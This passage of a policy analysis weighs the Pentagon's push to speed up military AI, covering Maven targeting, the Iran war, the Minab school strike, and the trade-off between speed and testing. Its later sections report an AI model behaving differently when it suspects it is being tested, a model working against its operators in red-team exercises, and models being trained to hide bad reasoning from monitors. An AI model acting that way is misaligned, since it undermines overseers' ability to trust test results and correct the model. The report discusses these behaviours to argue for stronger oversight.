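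An algorithm's accuracy also depends on the conditions in which it is used. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how poorly the algorithms suited Ukraine in early 2022, when they weren't adapted to snow or even to tanks. Staff gathered new images and had vendors retrain the models overnight. Maven's algorithms later learned to look for Chinese warships from a drone, but they could recognise a Chinese destroyer only some of the time, despite a huge amount of data from the region. A commander in Iran would learn fairly little from an average accuracy measured in exercises in the United States.

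### The pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and made 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), are for the number of targets the system can process, not the number hit: about 1,000 a day before language models were added and 5,000 after.

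The Army has a more ambitious goal. Probasco writes that its leaders hope firing units will one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, which includes dismissing targets as well as choosing them. In the exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If 20 people shared the work equally around the clock, and each target needed only one of them, they would have this much time:

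| Pace | One target every | Time per target with 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, average over 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Iran, first 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Reported capacity of 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes |
| Goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

Even on the first day, the pace of the war was well below the goal. Twenty-nine minutes could be enough to check a simple target properly. The military also had far more than 20 people working on Iran and had chosen many of the targets before the war, though staff must have considered some they never struck. So the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check.

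American targeting doctrine requires staff to identify the target positively, estimate the harm to civilians and get a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Nobody can do all that in 72 seconds unless most of the work is already complete. The 72-second goal is realistic only if software does much of the checking or most decisions are easy dismissals, and testers would need to show that the software can be trusted with that work.

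Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can tell how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct. That is clearly true of outsiders but less certain for insiders, because the military may have classified assessments of what it hit. Even those assessments would cover mainly the targets it struck and would miss the ones that Maven overlooked.

### Operators who stop checking

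Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. The Pentagon has a documented case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and their crews had learned to trust the system's output. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that operators had no way to question the system's interpretation of sensor data when its assumptions stopped holding.

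The Patriot did only one job and had been tested for decades. More tests of the same kind might not have saved the three men. Testers also needed to find out what a crew would do when the machine was wrong, which is why the sixth step above matters so much.

Targeting software gives people similar reasons to stop checking. An officer told Manson how he agreed with one Maven detection after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the detections were good, he was right to accept them, and his speed doesn't prove he was careless. But a person who has accepted 200 correct answers in a row is less likely to notice when the next one is wrong. Language models may make this worse, because their bad answers are as fluent as their good ones.

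Kane and Chaudhry also cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at about 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

CSIS is more optimistic and argues that Maven can speed up decisions without harming judgment, since people still validate what the AI marks. But its strongest evidence, that 20 people can do the work of 2,000, measures productivity and not how many errors those 20 people catch. AI can also detect things that people miss. In one live raid, an early Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

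Testers could settle much of this by mixing known errors in with real detections and counting how many the operators catch at different speeds. If operators caught nearly all of them at 30 minutes each and half of them at 72 seconds, the Army would know how many more errors they would miss if it met its goal. Kane and Chaudhry recommend such experiments. If the Pentagon has run them on Maven, it doesn't seem to have published the results.

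### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. The evidence so far points mainly to old intelligence that people didn't check, rather than to the AI error many suspected, though overreliance on AI may have contributed.

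The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and others reported on 11 March that military investigators had concluded early on that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reported that officers at Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still listed the school as part of the Iranian military base next door. The Washington Post (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old information was a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the law of war requires.

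Senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, according to CNN reporting carried by the television station KEYT in the summer. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. In mid-July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders still hadn't ordered the usual detailed review of the intelligence. A month later, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error.

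In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. Erfan's newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, in which officials involved in the review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The newsletter's headline goes well beyond what the officials said, because AI was only one of the four causes they named. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) describes the same review, but Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, a party to the war, so its article adds little independent support.

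These accounts can all be true. "Overreliance on AI" might mean that staff let software do work that analysts used to spend hours on, so nobody looked closely at the building. A program that ranks targets could have worked as designed and still ranked the school if the database listed it as part of a base. The staffing cuts apparently affected an office that works on protecting civilians, and no public account seems to connect the strike with the vacancies in the Responsible AI Division.

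A score above 60% on object recognition would probably not have saved the school, because the error was in the data and commanders had gone ahead despite a warning. To catch this kind of failure, testers would have to run an exercise at wartime speed with out-of-date entries planted in the target database, and see whether anyone stops the strike.

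## The case for speed and the case for oversight

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race won by the side that learns fastest, and that therefore "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GAO and the Pathway argue that oversight speeds adoption, because troops use tools they trust, and they trust tools that somebody has checked. Both sides want the military to use more AI, but they disagree about what is slowing adoption.

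### The race with China

A country that fields a decisive weapon second may not get another chance. In a debate recorded in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. Michèle Flournoy, a former head of Pentagon policy, warned in a statement to the Senate that better AI might let China fight at a tempo the United States couldn't match. She concluded that the Pentagon should adopt "responsible AI" faster, so she saw no conflict between speed and oversight.

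China is certainly trying to put AI to military use. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defense institutes dominate, but smaller suppliers increasingly win work. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, procurement documents show China testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets, among other uses.

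A contract notice shows that someone bought a product, but not whether soldiers use it, whether it works, or how many months China is ahead or behind. Hegseth himself wrote that the United States has a lead, and the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promised to "extend" it. If the United States does lead, it can spend a few weeks on testing with less risk than a country that is behind. The lead may be smaller than claimed, though, and intelligence agencies may know things about China that the public doesn't.

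The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which largely supports the strategy, describes the AI race as an adoption contest, won by the military that spreads good tools most widely. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) take the same view in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Radha Plumb ran the CDAO until January 2025.) If this view is right, Hegseth's order that other projects copy the pace-setting ones matters more than his 30-day target for new models, because a unit gains more from using an older model well than from having a new one it ignores.

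*The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) questions whether the Pentagon is good at recognising a revolution in warfare. In the 1950s the Army reorganised itself into "Pentomic" battle groups for a nuclear battlefield. It spent nearly a decade on the experiment and found the groups too small for sustained combat. In the 2000s it spent tens of billions of dollars on Future Combat Systems, a plan for automated and unmanned formations, then cancelled it. Plummer's claim that AI had not yet transformed warfare, written two months before the war in Iran, looks weaker now. His examples are still relevant because Hegseth wants the military to redesign its tactics and procedures as if today's AI had existed when it created them.

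### Learning speed and the cost of delay

Small differences in learning speed can compound. Suppose a system makes 100 kinds of error, and each update removes 10% of those that remain. A military that updates monthly will have 28 left after a year, while one that updates quarterly will have 66. This is the best argument for short update cycles. But if the monthly updates are so rushed that each removes only 3% of the errors, 69 will remain, slightly more than with quarterly updates.

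People can't fix an error until they notice it, so learning speed depends partly on testing. The Navy's AI strategy, as described by The Decoder, aims to shorten the "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a military response, but this metric doesn't measure whether the response was correct.

Jon Lindsay points out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI benefits from plentiful data and many opportunities to learn, whereas wars are rare and chaotic. A military at peace has to learn mostly from exercises, and its real enemies will try to behave differently from the simulated ones. Lindsay's point about data still applies, although his 2023 joke that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away now looks wrong.

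Delaying the use of AI does waste working hours. Plumb and Horowitz say that AI can help produce a contract in hours rather than weeks, and they worry that the department has cut staff without giving those who remain the tools to make up for the loss. The Decoder reports that a Navy program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If the Navy does that task once a week, it loses almost 160 hours of work for every week of delay. These examples concern planning and office work, though, and there seems to be no public estimate of how many battles or lives the military would lose by spending a month on testing.

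Most of the known delay also comes from security approval, which accounts for Kane and Chaudhry's figure of 12 to 18 months, rather than from accuracy testing. Once a platform is approved, new models can be added almost immediately. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The race argument therefore supports faster security approvals much more strongly than it supports less testing. The Pentagon also already had orders to move faster. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts Hegseth's AI-acceleration strategy as the department's third in four years.

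### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth doesn't define "alignment", and his sentence means quite different things depending on the definition.

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intended. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reads Hegseth's sentence this way. The Chief Digital and AI Office's glossary defines alignment more broadly, as a measure of whether a generative model's behavior and outputs represent human preferences or values. It includes aesthetic preferences under the "alignment problem", so imperfect alignment could cover risks that are easy to accept, such as a chatbot writing ugly prose.

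Hegseth may also have meant alignment between offices. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he uses the word once for orders that fit the White House's AI plan and once for policies that fit his own directives. In the passage about blockers, he is impatient with "equities", Pentagon jargon for the interests that different offices want to protect. If so, he was telling officials not to wait until everyone agrees, which is sensible advice in a department of three million people. But the Navy repeated the sentence in its own strategy, where The Decoder interprets it as referring to AI systems.

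If the sentence is about AI, it is trivially true, because no model is perfectly aligned and a military that insisted on perfection would never use one. Officials need to know how much imperfection they may accept and for which uses, and Hegseth gives them no limit.

A model that confuses trucks with tanks in fog is making an ordinary error, because it has the right goal but isn't good enough at it. A misaligned model, strictly speaking, has learned the wrong goal, so making it more capable can make the results worse. CNAS describes an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right.

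If the enemy vehicles in every exercise sit under camouflage nets, a model may learn to detect the nets rather than the vehicles. It would still score very well, and fast feedback from more exercises of the same kind would not reveal the fault. Hegseth proposes to field imperfect systems, learn from them and fix them, but this works only for faults that show up.

Some models also appear to notice when people are testing them. CNAS reports that on certain evaluations Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. CNAS acknowledges that most of the worst behavior researchers have seen occurred in contrived experiments rather than in normal use. Even so, a good test result is weaker evidence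 if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

### A drafting tool and a targeting aid

Whether speed is worth the risk depends on the use. Suppose testers want six more weeks with each of two tools.

Suppose an office uses an AI tool to draft one report a week. The tool cuts the work from 200 hours to five, as in Michael's example, but it hasn't been tested, and correcting its mistakes takes 20 hours per report.

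The other tool helps troops find missile launchers during a war. Suppose it would let them destroy ten more launchers a week, and that each launcher they miss kills one soldier. Suppose also that each wrong strike it causes kills four civilians. With these invented numbers, the six weeks look like this:

| | Drafting tool | Targeting aid, two wrong strikes a week | Targeting aid, five wrong strikes a week |
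|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | 1,170 staff hours | 60 soldiers' lives | 60 soldiers' lives |
| Cost of errors if used now | 120 staff hours | 48 civilian lives | 120 civilian lives |

The office should start using the drafting tool now. For the targeting aid, the break-even point is 2.5 wrong strikes a week, and only testing can show whether the tool is above or below it. In his sentence, Hegseth assumes the answer.

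Adding up lives like this is crude, and the law of war doesn't let a commander skip feasible precautions just because doing so would save more lives overall. But the result also depends heavily on whether there is a war. In peacetime there are no launchers to destroy, so no one dies because of a six-week wait. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, which in this case would mean counting 60 deaths even in peacetime, when they wouldn't occur.

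He could reply that wars start suddenly, and that troops need to practise with a tool before they depend on it. That is a good reason to put the targeting aid into exercises straight away, where testers can study it too, but not to use it for real strikes before the testers finish.

The two tools also differ in how easily people can catch and undo mistakes. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that human oversight can work in lower-stakes settings, where errors are visible and people can revisit decisions, but works less well in a crisis. CSIS's *Help Wanted* similarly contrasts war with recommending films, where it may be fine to go ahead without knowing what mistakes to expect.

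Hegseth's comparison holds for most office work, though some office tools can do harm. A contract that omits the right to inspect test data could cause trouble for years, and Congress relies on reports like Michael's to oversee the department. The comparison is much less convincing for targeting, where Hegseth would need evidence about the particular tool and war.

### Whether checking creates trust

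The argument that oversight speeds up adoption appeals to commanders more than an ethical argument does. Kane and Chaudhry write that a commander "only fields what has passed a test they trust". If they are right, skipping a six-week test saves no time, because troops will ignore the tool for longer than that.

Troops have often rejected equipment. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, mentions logistics software that worked on paper but failed in an operational theater, and radios that passed every laboratory test but overheated in the field. Since the radios had been tested, the examples are better evidence that troops reject equipment that doesn't work than that they reject equipment nobody has tested. Plummer wants operators to define trust, using questions such as whether a system works over a bad connection and whether it fails gracefully.

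GenAI.mil is strong evidence that people don't wait for tests before using AI. It had more than two million users in one week, although the Pentagon has no office that can test such models at the necessary scale. Many of those users had presumably tried similar chatbots at home, and their commanders wanted them to use AI. People can also trust a system too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

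Trust in AI tools often comes from habit, convenience or orders rather than checking. Checking can justify that trust, and sometimes it should reduce it. If the department tests ten tools and three fail, oversight rightly slows the adoption of those three and gives troops a better reason to rely on the other seven.

The trust argument is probably strongest for uses where mistakes are serious and someone has to answer for them. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, because the most valuable uses require giving a model more access and authority. An officer may let an untested chatbot draft an email but refuse to let an agent operate on a command network.

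Plumb and Horowitz call the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". They cite a program to modernise the military's operations centers, in which troops worked directly with engineers and senior leaders. The program produced a minimum working version in 18 months, and the military was using it worldwide six months later. This fits the experience of the 18th Airborne Corps with Maven. But Plumb's former office led the program, so she isn't a neutral judge, and neither case has a comparison group that received the same software without the testing.

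The Army could settle much of this with an experiment that gives 40 units the same tool but shows only half of them its test results, including its known weaknesses. If the informed units used the tool more for the tasks it does well and less for the others, that would support the trust argument. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

### Documents or checks

A supporter of Hegseth could accept everything above and still object that the Responsible AI programme didn't do much checking. It produced principles, tenets, a plan with 64 tasks, and a toolkit that teams could ignore. The Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* is also voluntary, and offers "abstracted risk models" for quantifying an AI system's overall risk. Plummer warns that AI could be "buried under a mountain of compliance paperwork", and that lawyers and policy officials may define trust in a way that mainly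 ensures there is someone to blame.

Much of this complaint is true. GAO found that the CDAO tracked finished tasks without measuring whether they changed anything, and nobody has published a list of systems that the programme corrected or stopped. The complaint would be just as fair if the division filled its seven vacancies with people who write guides.

But testers need some of those documents, especially the requirements they test against. In 2022 the CDAO also planned practical work in the form of an AI assurance test case, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support*, though the plan alone doesn't show that testing took place. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the department lacks standardised, comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended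 uses.

The objection is therefore a good reason to change what the staff do, but it doesn't justify leaving the posts empty. A few people can write a guide in a few months. Testing every new model takes far more people and time, so a short-staffed office will tend to produce guides instead.

### How acceleration and thin oversight affect each other

The best-supported effect is more work for each reviewer, because there are more models and updates to review. Kane and Chaudhry note that the number of frontier AI vendors on the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. If each vendor released a model every three months, testers would face 32 new models a year instead of four. The real increase is smaller, because some of the eight mainly supply computing and Pentagon components do some of the testing themselves,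 but the work per reviewer has very likely grown.

Acceleration can also draw attention away from oversight. Annett and Giordano argue that competition can make an institution less tolerant of deep evaluation. The monthly reports on speed make this plausible, but there is no direct evidence yet that a manager cancelled or shortened a test to improve a speed score.

Thin central oversight moves responsibility elsewhere. The Pathway already left most of the work to the components, vendors supply many of the benchmarks, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum makes commanders answer for how they use AI. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz welcomes the emphasis on human accountability. But a commander who doesn't know a tool's error rate can do little beyond taking the blame when it fails. There is good evidence that responsibility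 is spread thinly, but the evidence that Hegseth caused this is weak, because the arrangement dates from 2022.

Acceleration could also help oversight, since a department that depends on AI has more reason to pay for testing. Trump's memorandum supports this in part. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, he ordered plans for an AI test range and a reserve of outside experts, along with the standard testing methods. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. Kane and Chaudhry call the orders "aspirational" until Congress funds them. So far, acceleration has produced orders for more testing, but there is little sign of funding.

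Thin oversight probably speeds up deployment in the short run, because fewer people are in a position to object, but it may slow deployment later. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, even though it supports the strategy, warns that waivers can build up a hidden "compliance debt" that brings programs down when the military needs them most. This hasn't visibly happened yet, but if a waived test led to a disaster, the likely result would be a sudden ban on the tool and new rules for everyone else.

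### Remedies and what they would cost

Kane and Chaudhry's main proposal is the pace-setting project for staff, computing, data and evaluation. They want its leader to control a budget, and Michael to judge the project by results, such as engineers hired and cleared or contracts that secure the department's rights to its data. If the project hasn't moved money to these areas within two years, they think Hegseth should ask Congress for more. The project would compete with the other seven for funds. Its leader would come from a division that had three people in February, a difficulty Kane and Chaudhry acknowledge.

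Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testers, who would need money every year, security clearances and secure access to classified data. Congress has already ordered a defense AI institute at a university, but for training and basic research rather than regular evaluation. Kane and Chaudhry admit that the methods for testing general-purpose models "barely exist", so the first results might be disappointing.

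Plummer wants an independent team to try to break any AI system before it enters a "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. This would somewhat delay the tools whose mistakes matter most, but that seems worthwhile. He also wants Congress to require a formal assessment of whether operators trust a system. That would catch clumsy tools early, but the Patriot crews would probably have passed their own system unless the assessment had included planted errors.

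He would also have the CDAO report to the Secretary again, with the power to delay programs that operators don't trust. This would give the office much of the authority it lacks but do little for its independence.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute proposes a less burdensome approach, in which the Barrier Removal Board would attach continuous evaluation and audit records to each waiver and the department would measure "rollback time", or how long it takes to withdraw a bad update. Teams would have to keep logs and somebody would have to read them, but the project could go ahead in the meantime. Rollback time would also fit easily into Hegseth's monthly reports because it measures speed, and tracking it would encourage caution.

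CNAS proposes exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, to test whether the safeguards would stop it. The exercises need skilled people, and agencies could easily run them badly. For example, if officials punish a developer whenever a model's written reasoning reveals a bad intention, the developer may train the model to hide its reasoning. CNAS also recommends buying from at least two independent developers so that one model can check another, but that means testing two products. Finally, it proposes keeping cleared experts on standby through contracts with AI developers. This would bring in scarce skills quickly, but some of those experts might evaluate their own employer's models.

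Annett and Giordano want military doctrine to state where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decisions. This would be very easy to write down, but training officers to follow it would take much more effort, and without that training the doctrine would have little practical effect.
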